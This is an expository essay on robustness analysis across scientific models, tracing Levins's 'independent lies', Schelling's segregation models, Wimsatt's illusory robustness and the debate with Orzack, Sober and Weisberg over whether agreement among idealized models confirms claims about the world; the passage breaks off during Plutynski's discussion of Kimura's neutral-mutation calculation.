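# Robustness analysis across models and the problem of shared idealizations

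## What does it mean for a result to be robust across models?

Robustness analysis is a way of checking results that scientists derive from simplified models. A researcher changes a model's assumptions, or compares several models of the same thing, and looks for results that stay the same. *Robustness analysis*, a handbook survey by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), describes how ecologists do this with equations for animal populations and social scientists with simulations of where people choose to live. The ecologist Richard Levins made the strategy famous in the 1960s with the slogan that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers of science still disagree about how much trust a robust result deserves.

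### Models and their false assumptions

A model is a simplified description, often a set of equations or a computer program, of some part of the world, called the target system. The simplest model of a ball dropped from a great height includes only gravity, so the ball's speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second. Air also slows the real ball. Leaving out the air is an idealization, an assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target system but makes anyway to keep things simple.

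The model gives a speed of 9.8 metres per second after one second and 98 after ten. Both figures assume, falsely, that there is no air. We can test how much this matters by adding a drag force that grows with the square of the speed and keeps this ball from ever exceeding 40 metres per second. The speed is then 9.6 after one second and about 39 after ten. Leaving out the air therefore barely affected the one-second result but greatly changed the ten-second result, which nobody could have learned from the first model alone.

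A robust property is a result that all the models in a comparison share. For example, both models of the ball give a speed of roughly ten metres per second after one second. The core is the set of shared assumptions that researchers think produce the result, in this case the pull of gravity. If the core does produce it, researchers can state a robust theorem, a conditional claim of the form "other things equal, where the core holds, the robust property follows".

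Assumptions also differ in purpose. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni separate substantial assumptions, which describe a real cause at work in the target system, from tractability assumptions, which modellers make only so that they can solve the mathematics. The assumption that gravity pulls on the ball is substantial. The assumption that it pulls with the same strength at every height is a tractability assumption, because it is slightly false and modellers make it only to get an easier equation. Leaving out the air is a third kind, a "Galilean" assumption, which removes an interfering cause so that the cause of interest acts alone. Modellers hope that their results depend on the substantial assumptions and would still hold without the others.

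Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, uses a notation that makes the logic of the check easy to see. Write C for the core, A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the remaining assumptions, R for the result, and ⊢ for "together entail". A researcher first derives R from one model, then swaps A₁ for a different assumption A₁′ and derives R again:

C, A₁, A₂, A₃ ⊢ R

C, A₁′, A₂, A₃ ⊢ R

The second line establishes that R does not need A₁. It establishes nothing about A₂ and A₃, which appear in both models.

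### Three ways to vary a model

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, a study of a result about predators and their prey, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguished three kinds of robustness by what the researcher changes. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the same model is given different parameter values. It has structural robustness if it still holds when the model includes different causes, or represents the same causes in a different mathematical form. It has representational robustness if it still holds in a different mathematical framework, for instance when a simulation of individuals replaces equations about whole populations.

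The economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation can illustrate all of these. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked how far people might separate by colour through their own uncoordinated choices of where to live. He deliberately left out organized discrimination and differences of income, while granting that both might matter more in American cities. He scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board with 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and its neighbours are the occupants of the surrounding squares, eight at most. A household is content if at least half its neighbours are of its own kind. A discontented household moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, without trying to predict what anyone else will do.

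Schelling simulated this by hand. In the random starting position, the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one kind and 46% for the other, and 43 households were discontented. Each move made some contented households discontented, and they moved in turn. When everyone had settled, the average shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, although no household wanted more than half.

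Parameter robustness is the easiest kind to test here, and Schelling did much of the testing himself. In a version with 70 households along a line, where each household looked at four neighbours on either side, they sorted themselves into clusters of about 12. When he cut the neighbourhood to three on either side, the clusters shrank to 7 or 8 on average, but they still formed. They also formed when one group outnumbered the other by two to one. On the board, he reported, the order in which households move greatly affects the particular pattern but has little effect on its character. According to Houkes and colleagues, a weaker preference, for one-third like neighbours, is enough to produce homogeneous areas. The clustering is robust but the size of the clusters is not, so a claim of robustness means little until it specifies which result is supposed to stay the same, and how precisely.

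To test structural robustness, the modeller has to change the causes. Schelling's board has no rents, and both groups care about colour. *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang 2004) changes both features. In this model, all households earn the same income, and the price of a home rises with the number of occupied homes around it. White households slightly prefer white neighbours, while black households care only about price. Segregation still occurs, through a somewhat different mechanism. White households will pay extra to live near one another, which raises prices where they gather, and black households see no reason to pay the premium, so they live elsewhere.

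Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012) made a more drastic structural change in *Segregation That No One Seeks* by reversing the agents' preference. They placed 498 agents of three types on a grid of 35 by 35 squares and made each agent content only when its own type was not over-represented within its range of vision. When that range was short, the agents mixed more or less thoroughly, as one would expect, and formed only tiny clusters that soon dissolved. At intermediate ranges large segregated areas formed, but they disappeared once every agent could see the whole board. The paper attributes the effect to agents of the same type acting on similar information, a mechanism quite unlike Schelling's.

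So segregation appears both in models where people want neighbours like themselves and in models where they want the opposite. A preference for one's own kind cannot be in the core these models share, because some of them lack it, so their agreement, however broad, supports no robust theorem about such preferences. More generally, Houkes and Vaesen point out in *Robust!* that models may share a result without sharing any structure that could explain it. The analysis then produces a list of different ways the result might come about, without identifying the cause. Such a list is still useful, particularly to anyone inclined to infer people's motives from a map of where they live.

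Representational robustness calls for new mathematics. Schelling moved coins about and counted. Zhang proved a theorem, using a branch of game theory that studies populations whose members usually, though not always, make the choice that suits them best. In each period chance picks two locations, and the occupants may swap homes, or a household may move into a vacancy. The better a move is for those making it, the more probable it is, but they sometimes make a mistake. Zhang then defined a single quantity for the whole city, half the sum of everyone's utility, and showed that each move changes it by exactly the amount that the movers gain or lose. Leaving out a constant, it works out as

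ρ = s × (neighbouring pairs of white households) − (all neighbouring pairs of households),

where s is the strength of the white preference for white neighbours. Moves that raise ρ are likely and moves that lower it are rare. When mistakes are rare enough, the city therefore spends nearly all its time, in the long run, in the arrangements where ρ is highest. If there are few vacancies, the second term hardly varies, and ρ is highest when white households sit next to one another as much as possible. Any s above zero will do.

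That conclusion does not require a simulation or depend on a particular starting position. It is still not a very clean test of representational robustness, because Zhang changed the causes and the mathematics together. If segregation had failed to appear, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible. The new mathematics also describes the same kind of grid. Houkes and colleagues remark that successful examples of this kind of robustness are hard to find, and they suspect that testing for it is mainly useful when the result fails to hold. Their example comes from simulations of how scientists share information. When one group of modellers rebuilt the simulation around the exchange of arguments, earlier results did not reappear, and this helped them identify the assumptions responsible for the difference.

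### Agreement among models and agreement among experiments

Scientists have long trusted a result more when different experiments agree on it. The usual example is the physicist Jean Perrin's measurement of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He used several unrelated methods and got matching values. Agreement among models seems to support a result in the same way, and in 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt treated both kinds of agreement as forms of robustness.

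An obvious difference between experiments and models, though, is that the thing being measured affects an experiment's result. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, compares two ways of learning how fast an object is falling after one second: pointing a radar gun at it and calculating the speed from a model. The object's motion causes the radar gun's reading, so if the air had slowed the object more than expected, the reading would have been lower. The calculation would have given the same answer. Lehtinen concludes that an experimental result is itself empirical evidence, while a result derived from models bears on the world only when combined with other evidence, such as observations that support the core. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright pointed out another difference in 1991. Two instruments can both be working correctly, but two models of the same thing are often rivals that contradict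 each other.

Dethier thinks that philosophers have made too much of the contrast. People rightly rely on models of the solar system to date ancient eclipses. If there is good reason to think that a model is well built, its output can raise the probability of a claim about the world, and he argues that the same formula should apply to agreement among such outputs as to agreement among instruments. He may well be right about the formula, but he also expects the numbers that go into it to be usually less favourable for models, because of the circumstances in which people build many models.

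Modellers mostly need robustness analysis when they don't know how much their simplifications matter. For the ball, physics supplies a theory of drag, so anyone can calculate how much error comes from leaving out the air. No theory of cities lets a modeller calculate the error from leaving out rents, so the modeller has to add them and see what happens, then do the same for the next simplification. Where data are plentiful, modellers can instead test the model's predictions directly. That is difficult or impossible in much of economics, evolutionary biology and climate science, and Houkes and colleagues note that robustness analysis would be especially valuable there if it could stand in for such tests. Good data also rule out more of the candidate models. As Dethier observes, it is much easier to build a new model of the solar system that reproduces the broad movements of the planets than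 one that also gets the slow drift of Mercury's orbit right to within seconds of arc. So when a field has many live models of one phenomenon, researchers probably know little about it, and each model deserves only modest trust to begin with.

Research on Schelling's model fits this description. Muldoon and colleagues list studies that varied the preferences, movement rules, neighbourhoods and board layout. They know of none in which households with some preference for their own kind failed to segregate. They add that most of this work has not addressed whether the assumptions are accurate.

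One of the two main questions in the debate over robustness analysis is whether agreement among models is evidence. The studies certainly teach us something about Schelling-like models, but it is much less clear whether they should raise anyone's confidence that real neighbourhoods segregate for the reason Schelling proposed. Philosophers call this the question of whether robustness provides confirmation.

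The other question is how shared assumptions affect the value of the agreement. Every model described above assumes a closed population, in which households move around the city but none enter or leave it. No real city is like that. This is a shared idealization, a false assumption common to every model in a comparison. If it contributes to the result, comparing these models with one another will never reveal that. As Houkes and Vaesen write, "Robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints". The dispute is over how much confirmation, if any, is left once one accepts this point.

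## What did Levins mean by "the intersection of independent lies"?

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) was trying to combine two fields that had developed separately. Population geneticists studied how gene frequencies change within one species and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists studied the numbers of several interacting species in a changing environment and treated all members of a species as genetically alike. Evidence was growing that evolution can happen about as fast as populations rise and fall, so neither field could safely ignore what the other studied.

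### Why not model everything?

Levins rejected the obvious plan of building a "brute force" model that matched the real system part for part. He estimated that it would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured parameters. Some of the parameters were still only vaguely defined, and many would take a lifetime each to measure. Nobody could solve the equations on paper, and they would overwhelm even good computers. Any solution would also be such a complicated expression of the parameters that it would mean nothing to readers. Computers have since improved enormously, but researchers still have to measure parameters such as death rates in the field, and a long formula is still hard to understand.

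Levins concluded that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision together. Roughly, a general model applies to many species and places, a realistic one includes the causes actually at work, and a precise one gives exact numbers. He described three strategies, each sacrificing one of these qualities.

Many fishery biologists sacrificed generality. They studied the short-term behaviour of one organism, measured the parameters relevant to it, and used a computer to get precise predictions for that situation. Physicists who moved into biology mostly sacrificed realism. They wrote general predator-prey equations that left out time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. They hoped, as physicists do when they ignore friction, that small departures from reality would cause only small errors and that many errors would cancel out. Levins and the ecologist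 Robert MacArthur sacrificed precision. Their models, often just graphs, specify whether one quantity rises or falls with another but not the exact equation. Their predictions are comparisons, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized this argument in 1993, and Levins replied the same year. Odenbaugh's *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003) defended the trade-off as a claim about the practice of model building as well as the formal properties of models.

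Even the most flexible model contains false assumptions, and its user may not know which of them matter. Levins compared this with reading a map. Everyone knows that places next to each other on the map are next to each other on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a model in population biology, it isn't always obvious which features, like the fibres, belong only to the model. His remedy was to look for robust theorems, "relatively free of the details of the model", by comparing models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem differently. The "lies" are the models, and their "intersection" is what they agree on, which is supposed to be true.

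### Three models of an uncertain environment

Levins's own example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment will evolve broad niches and tend towards polymorphism. A species with a broad niche can cope with a wide range of conditions, and polymorphism is the coexistence of distinct types within one population. Levins derived the claim in three models.

The fitness-set model has two environments, say wet and dry. Each type of individual does best in certain conditions, and its fitness, roughly the number of its surviving offspring, falls as conditions depart from them. Levins gave every type the same curve of decline, although he knew the curves may differ in nature. Suppose conditions are wet 60% of the time. A wet specialist leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry, a dry specialist does the reverse, and a generalist leaves 0.8 in both.

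If wet and dry patches are so finely mixed that every individual meets many of both, the population grows at the ordinary average, 0.6W₁ + 0.4W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are its fitness in wet and dry conditions. Wet specialists average 1.28, dry specialists 0.92 and generalists 0.8. By this measure, a mixture can't do better than its best type, so the best population consists entirely of wet specialists.

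If whole generations are wet or dry instead, growth compounds at a long-run rate of W₁^0.6 × W₂^0.4 per generation. This rate is about 0.8 for both wet specialists and generalists and about 0.5 for dry specialists, so a population of any single type shrinks. A population with 62% wet specialists and 38% dry specialists grows at a long-run rate of 1.12, because its fitness is about 1.32 in wet generations and 0.88 in dry ones.

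This result requires environments that differ by more than a single individual can tolerate. If the generalist left 1.5 offspring in both environments, a population of generalists would do best in either case. The model also leaves out inheritance, so it can't explain how a population would keep its mix at 62%. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom later built on the fitness-set approach in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* to work out how much diversity is best in a fluctuating environment.

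For another model, Levins used the calculus of variations, which finds the best shape for a whole curve. Conditions now form a continuum, and P(s) is the frequency of condition s. The fitness curve W(s) can have any shape, provided that the area under it equals a constant, C, so the population has a fixed total fitness to distribute over the possible conditions. Fitness assigned to one condition brings no benefit in any other, however similar.

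In a finely mixed environment, growth is ∫W(s)P(s)ds, which is greatest when the whole budget goes to the most common condition. In an environment that varies over time, the long-run growth rate is ∫P(s) log W(s) ds. The logarithm makes a fitness close to zero ruinous, so every condition that occurs must get something. The best curve turns out to be W(s) = C × P(s), which gives a growth rate of

log C + ∫P(s) log P(s) ds.

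The second term is the negative of the environment's uncertainty. In a more variable environment, the best fitness curve is flatter and the niche is broader. This model has no separate types of individual, but Levins added that polymorphism is best if the ideal curve is wider than any one type can achieve.

Levins thought the theorem was more robust because both the fitness-set model and the budget model led to it, even though they describe environments so differently. But he also stated that both models work out the best possible population and leave out the genetics that would have to produce it. He expected only that populations would differ in the direction of their optima, and he admitted that even this was not obvious.

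So he tried a model with one gene that has two variants. Each individual has two copies, which makes three genotypes, each with its own fitness in the two environments. Inheritance now restricts which populations are possible. With random mating, for example, at most half of the individuals can be heterozygotes, which carry one copy of each variant. Levins relied on the geneticist R. A. Fisher's earlier result that, under fairly general conditions, selection moves a population towards the gene frequencies that maximize the average logarithm of individual fitness. If every individual meets a fine mixture of environments, this again amounts to maximizing the ordinary average. If each individual lives in only one environment, selection maximizes p log W₁ + (1 − p) log W₂, where p is the frequency of the first environment.

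If an uncertain environment is varied enough, the niche again broadens, and a mixture of genotypes does better than heterozygotes alone would. But this model agrees only partly with the others. Polymorphism can also arise in a finely mixed environment with no uncertainty, if heterozygotes are fittest on average. One of Levins's graphs of an uncertain environment also has two favoured gene frequencies, one polymorphic and the other specialized. In his closing statement of the theorem, Levins leaves out polymorphism and claims only that uncertainty broadens niches, while environments that are diverse but certain lead to specialization.

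All three models represent uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of fitness or, equivalently, by multiplying fitnesses. This penalizes a population for doing very badly in any common environment, so it is a good candidate for the core. It is also realistic when conditions change between generations, because growth multiplies over generations. All three models also assume that the frequencies of the environments are fixed and that fitness does not depend on crowding or on other species. Comparing the models does not test the effect of these shared idealizations.

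Levins reported support for the same theorem from work on habitat selection, food supply and ways of getting food. Variation over time, patchy habitats and low productivity all seemed to act by making the environment more uncertain. He therefore called uncertainty a "sufficient parameter", a single quantity that carries most of the important information about many lower-level details. But the effects of uncertainty alone do not reveal whether a habitat is changeable, patchy or poor in food.

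### A theorem that did not survive

Levins contrasted this with a fragile theorem, that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase have smaller average populations. He stated that one can derive it from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r is its intrinsic rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. The biologist Egbert Leigh had shown in 1965 that it also holds in a system of many predator and prey species without any K. So two rather different models agreed, and Levins still did not trust the result. He traced both derivations to the same feature. A high r makes a population recover faster when it is small, but it also makes it crash faster when it is too large. Nobody had intended r to mean that, and whether it is true of a real species depends on how the species uses its resources.

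He also pointed out that one extra term can reverse the result. Suppose that outside predators kill a constant fraction m of the population per unit of time, which adds −mx to the right-hand side. If r is greater than m, the population settles at K(1 − m/r). With K at 1,000 and m at 0.2, it settles at 500 when r is 0.4 and at 800 when r is 1, so faster growth now means a larger population.

Even without predators, whether the claim holds depends on what disturbs the population. If bursts of immigration keep pushing numbers above K, a species with a high r drops back sooner and has a lower average. But if K itself alternates between 50 and 150 for equal periods, a species with a very low r hovers near 75, while one with a very high r follows K up and down and averages about 100. Levins suspected that the theorem was a case of "examining a map under the microscope". He wanted to know what produced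 an agreement between models as well as whether they agreed, and here the agreement was a side effect of how the equations define r.

### Newspapers and independence

According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* (Taylor 2000), the slogan echoes advice once given to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, which was to look for the truth where independent lies intersect. If two papers with opposed owners both report that a strike has closed the docks, neither owner's bias is likely to explain their agreement. But if both copied the story from one government press release, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the release itself.

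Taylor thinks "robustness" was an unfortunate word because it suggests a solid result. On his reading, Levins cared about continuing to model and saw any truth that modelling produced as provisional. Much of the 1966 paper supports him. Levins wrote there that a model is validated by the good, testable hypotheses it generates, and that people usually outgrow a model when their questions change. But he also wrote that the fragile theorem "cannot be asserted as a biological fact", which suggests he thought a robust one could be.

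Levins also did not explain how to tell whether the lies are independent. In *Strategies of abstraction*, Levins (2006) repeated that we need independent models because each is partly false, and conceded that he had not originally dealt with how to choose them.

### Wimsatt and illusory robustness

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended Levins's idea beyond models. He described a general procedure for anything people can detect, measure or derive in more than one way. Examples include seeing and touching the same table, and deriving one physical law from different sets of assumptions. The investigator has to compare several independent ways of reaching a result, find out how far their agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain any failures. Wimsatt thought all these practices are ways to separate what is real or reliable from what is an artifact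 of one point of view.

He supported this with simple probability. If each step in an argument has a probability p₀ of being wrong, and errors are independent, an argument with m steps is free of error with probability (1 − p₀)^m. An argument with ten steps, each 95% reliable, is only about 60% reliable. But m independent ways of reaching a conclusion, each with probability p₀ of failure, all fail with probability p₀^m. Three such ten-step arguments, if independent, would all fail only about 6% of the time.

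That calculation depends heavily on independence. If all three arguments share one step, the probability that at least one of them is sound can't exceed 95%, and adding more arguments with the same step won't raise that limit. The calculation also treats errors as occasional accidents, whereas an idealization is false from the start. To apply it to models, one has to read p₀ as the probability that a false assumption spoils the result, which the modeller usually doesn't know.

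Wimsatt quoted Levins's later description of robustness analysis as "sampling from a space of possible models", and noted that nobody can be sure the sample is representative. He regarded the method as a heuristic, a useful shortcut whose failures are systematic. He used "illusory robustness" for cases in which people wrongly presume, on weak evidence, that their methods or models are independent.

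His main example is group selection, in which natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it. Group selection was possible in all of them, but almost all implied that it would matter only under extreme conditions that are rare in nature. This looked like a perfect example of a robust result, but when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection had a strong effect under a wide range of conditions and could even outweigh individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

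The conflict led Wade to re-examine the models. He identified five assumptions common among them, all biologically unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One was that a trait depends on a single gene, which Wade's own experiments contradicted. Another was, in effect, that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction affect selection far more. Experiments on laboratory beetles can't establish how much group selection matters in the wild, but they revealed a problem with the models that the agreement among them had hidden.

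Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and some were sceptical, so their opinions do not explain why they all made assumptions that counted against it. Wimsatt blamed shared habits of simplification, especially thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals. He returned to the case in a chapter of *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, edited by Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), and recalled his proposed remedy of checking a model's assumptions at more than one level. A simplification that seems harmless to someone thinking about individuals may look plainly unrealistic to someone thinking about how groups form and reproduce.

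## Can agreement among false models confirm a claim about the world?

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober (1993) asked what follows when several models agree. They took Levins to mean that robustness can be evidence for a biological claim independently of any observation. Checking for robustness means examining equations, not organisms, so this would be a way to learn about organisms without looking at any. Orzack and Sober doubted that this could work, and they based their argument on what a researcher might know about the models.

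### What the researcher knows

Suppose a researcher knows that at least one of the models M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ is true, but not which one. If every model entails a result R, then R must be true, because a true model can't entail a falsehood. For example, a farmer might know that the eggs on a crop belong to one of two beetle species and have an accurate model of each. If both models imply that the eggs will hatch before May, the farmer can conclude that they will without identifying the species.

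Models known to be false can agree on a true result or a false one, because false assumptions can entail both. Suppose three models of a dropped ball all ignore air resistance and set the acceleration due to gravity at 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 metres per second squared. All three imply that the ball is falling faster than 9 metres per second after one second, which is true. All three also imply that it is falling faster than 90 metres per second after ten seconds, which is false because drag holds it to about 39.

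Finally, the researcher may not know whether any of the models is true. Orzack and Sober concluded that the shared result, R, is unproven here too, since all the models might be false. Still, probability theory implies that R is at least as probable as the claim that one of the models is true. Rival models can't both be true, so their probabilities add, and five rivals with a probability of 10% each make R at least 50% probable. But a model that contains an idealization has a probability of zero, so adding more such models doesn't raise this minimum.

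Agreement among models guarantees that a result is true only if one of the models is correct. Levins couldn't appeal to this guarantee because he called his models lies. Houkes and colleagues give the example of a version of Schelling's segregation model in which households look beyond their immediate neighbours, and modellers can set the distance anywhere up to the length of the board. A result that holds at every distance must hold in a real city if one of these models is correct for that city, but the agreement doesn't guarantee this if all the models are unrealistic in some relevant way.

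Orzack and Sober also suggested that agreement among false models may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world". The three models of the ball agree on the wrong speed because they all leave out the air. Levins had given much the same explanation in 1966, when he traced the claim about a species' rate of increase to the way both models defined r. So both sides accepted that agreement can mislead, but disagreed about whether a researcher can do anything about it.

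### Levins's reply

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) objected to sorting models into true and false. Most scientific models are partly true and partly false, which makes them false in formal logic. He wanted to know which conclusions come from a model's true part.

He wrote C for the part that all the models have in common and V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that vary. In his notation, letters side by side mean "and", a plus sign means "or", and ⇒ means "implies". Suppose that a researcher derives R from every combination:

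CV₁ ⇒ R, CV₂ ⇒ R, CV₃ ⇒ R, …

It follows that

C(V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …) ⇒ R.

If the Vs exhaust the admissible alternatives, one of them has to hold. The bracket then adds nothing to C, and

C ⇒ R.

In the example of the falling ball, let C be the assumption that gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second and that air can only slow it down. Let V₁ be "there is no air resistance" and V₂ "there is some air resistance, of whatever strength and form". With V₁ the speed after ten seconds is 98 metres per second, and with V₂ it is lower. These are the only two possibilities, so C alone implies that the speed is at most 98 metres per second, whatever the law of drag.

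This reasoning is valid, and it is closer to Orzack and Sober's position than the tone of the exchange suggests. If C is true and the Vs exhaust the alternatives, one of the combined models must be true, and Orzack and Sober agreed that in that case the shared result must also be true.

However, researchers can rarely examine every alternative. V₂ in the example is a broad condition that covers infinitely many laws of drag. Modellers usually examine particular equations, such as drag that grows with the square of the speed, and a list of these leaves out most of the possibilities. Even a long run of successes does not rule out a failure. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

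Levins answered that a more inclusive set of Vs gives more confidence that C implies R. He thought that if the alternatives cover enough of the possibilities, researchers may conclude that R *usually* follows from C. He admitted that this is dull as mathematics but said it "may be good biology". Biologists are often satisfied with a generalization that applies to most tropical forests, whereas no mathematician would bother to prove that a class of equations "often" has a solution. For Levins, the purpose of the search is to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding the system.

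To say that a result R "usually" holds is to claim something about how often it occurs in nature, but the modeller has only counted models. If R holds in 19 of 20 variants of a lake model, that does not mean it holds in 95% of lakes. Levins wrote that modellers introduce the variable assumptions, the Vs, "for convenience or because each might hold for some cases". A variant that describes some real lakes is relevant to how many lakes have the property, while one that merely makes the equations solvable is relevant only to whether the result depends on that simplification.

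Another problem is that Levins described C both as the common part of all the models and as the core relationships that researchers are confident of or wish to test, and these may differ. If B stands for the relationships that researchers believe and S for the idealizations that the models share, then the common part of the models is BS. The algebra gives BS ⇒ R but not B ⇒ R, however many Vs the researcher tries. Five of the group-selection models that Wade surveyed made all five of the unrealistic assumptions he identified. In a comparison of those five models, all of these assumptions would be part of S. Levins's formula therefore shows where Orzack and Sober's worry applies but does not remove it.

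In his 1993 reply, Levins denied that he was offering a way to reach the truth without observation. He wrote that researchers use observation when they choose the core and select plausible variable parts, and again when they test the predictions that follow from the core. He concluded that if the variable parts span the range of plausible assumptions, researchers can be more confident that the shared conclusion depends on the core. If they are also confident that the core is true, they have strong support for the conclusion. Comparing the models can't supply confidence that the core is true. Any truth in the result therefore comes from a core that researchers already had reason to believe, although Levins's 1966 slogan made truth seem to emerge from a collection of lies.

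### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, accepted that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models and arbitrary results. But he pointed out that scientists look for models with a common structure and then link that structure to the result, rather than comparing arbitrary sets. He divided robustness analysis into four steps, which can overlap in practice. His main example is a result about how pesticides affect predators and their prey, but the steps also fit Levins's theorem about niches.

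The researcher first gathers diverse models and looks for a robust property. Levins's three models of an uncertain environment all imply that uncertainty broadens the niche. The researcher then looks for the core that produces this property. All three models average the logarithms of fitness, or do something mathematically equivalent. Next, the researcher interprets the mathematics as a claim about real organisms, for instance by reading the average of logarithms as growth that compounds from one generation to the next. Finally, the researcher finds out what would break the connection between the core and the property. In the fitness-set model, uncertainty makes no difference if one type of individual copes well with every condition.

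The outcome is a robust theorem of the form "other things equal, if the core is present, the robust property will be too." Weisberg hoped that the last step might eventually replace "other things equal" with a precise list of the conditions under which the core fails to produce the result.

Finding the core is easiest when the same piece of mathematics appears in every model, because the researcher can then isolate it and prove that it produces the result. Models in different mathematical frameworks may represent the same cause differently or at different levels of detail. Weisberg acknowledged that theorists sometimes must rely on judgement and experience to decide whether such models share a core. The robust theorem then depends partly on an opinion about which features count as similar.

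### Low-level confirmation

None of this yet explains why a theorem about models should apply to animals. Weisberg's answer was "low-level confirmation", meaning evidence that a mathematical framework can adequately represent a certain kind of system. Scientists get such evidence mainly by using the framework to make correct predictions. They seldom discuss it in research articles, but they rely on it whenever they write down a model.

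Weisberg illustrated this with logistic growth, in which a population levels off at some maximum. Suppose a biologist watches a population grow logistically for 20 generations. Predicting that it will continue to do so is reasonable but risky. It is much safer to claim that *if* it continues to grow logistically, the logistic equation will continue to predict its size. The biologist can be almost certain of this conditional because of past experience with the mathematics. Weisberg thought the same kind of experience allows researchers to treat a mathematical connection between core and result as a causal one.

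A robust theorem is much riskier than the conditional about logistic growth, though. "If it grows logistically, the logistic equation will fit" is nearly true by definition. "If the environment is uncertain, niches will broaden" is a claim about the effect of one cause among many, and "other things equal" has to cover all the others. Low-level confirmation also can't distinguish between results. Evidence that differential equations can describe falling bodies supports using equations with drag and equations without it, although they give very different speeds after ten seconds.

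The evidence for a framework may also cover only some conditions. Differential equations treat population size as a continuous quantity. This is harmless for a million hares, but in such an equation a population can fall to a third of a hare and then recover. If researchers have tested the framework only on large populations, they have little reason to trust its results for small ones.

Weisberg wrote that robustness analysis identifies robust theorems but does not confirm them. Their confirmation comes from whatever evidence supports the mathematical framework. He therefore agreed with Orzack and Sober that comparing models is no substitute for data, but disagreed with them about whether anyone was treating it as a substitute.

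### Is the core present in the real system?

A conditional can't predict anything by itself. To predict that the niches of some real species will broaden, a researcher must establish that the core is present and that no other cause overrides it. Weisberg considered direct investigation the most reliable way to do this. But researchers often turn to robustness analysis because the data are hard to get, so he proposed an alternative. He argued that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon shares the same core, "it is very likely that the real-world phenomenon has a corresponding causal structure". Someone who then observes the robust property in a real system could infer that the core is probably producing it.

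This goes well beyond the rest of his account, and it isn't convincing as it stands. The models of segregation described earlier vary a great deal, but they all have a closed population. That doesn't make it likely that people never move into or out of real cities. Modellers include some features because they have evidence for them and others because they make the mathematics easier, and either kind can appear in every model. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about the world, which the inference was supposed to replace.

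Inferring the cause of an observed result also requires information about systems without the core. Suppose a researcher thinks a system is as likely to have the core as to lack it, and R occurs in 90% of systems with the core. If R occurs in only 10% of systems without it, observing R raises the probability of the core from 50% to 90%. If R occurs in 60% of systems without it, the probability rises only to 60%. Comparing models that all contain the core can help establish the 90% figure, but it can't show whether R occurs in 10% or 60% of systems without the core.

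To test whether the core of a model causes a result, researchers have to remove the core and see whether the result disappears. Climate scientists do this when they run their models without the increase in carbon dioxide. According to Lehtinen, these runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C, which supports the causal link between carbon dioxide and warming. In Muldoon and colleagues' model of segregation, by contrast, large segregated areas formed even when nobody preferred neighbours of their own kind. Observing segregation is therefore weaker evidence for such a preference than the earlier models suggested.

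In his conclusion, Weisberg said a theorist needs more than a varied set of models to assert that the robust property occurs in a given case. The theorist must also argue that the core is present, either by finding it directly or by gathering evidence that it is common in similar systems, and show that nothing interferes. In 1993, Levins had drawn a related distinction among three uses of a theoretical result: predicting what a particular system will do, claiming what would happen if nothing else interfered, and identifying only the direction in which some process pushes. A claim about direction requires much less knowledge of the other causes, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

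### Discovery and justification

Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, looked for a middle position. She described robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". She wrote that scientists wouldn't stake their careers on a robust theorem, but that it is indirectly or partially confirmed if they can show that the false assumptions are harmless. Orzack and Sober told her they had no objection to using models to show that something is possible in principle, which they regarded as part of discovering hypotheses rather than justifying them. Plutynski replied that scientists often use the same derivation for both purposes.

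Her main example is a calculation that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1968. It concerns neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm the organism. A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene has 2N copies in total. If each copy mutates with probability u per generation, about 2Nu new mutations appear. A new neutral mutation has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to the whole population. The rate at which such mutations replace the older versions is therefore

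2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

The size of the population cancels out. A large population produces more mutations, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of spreading.

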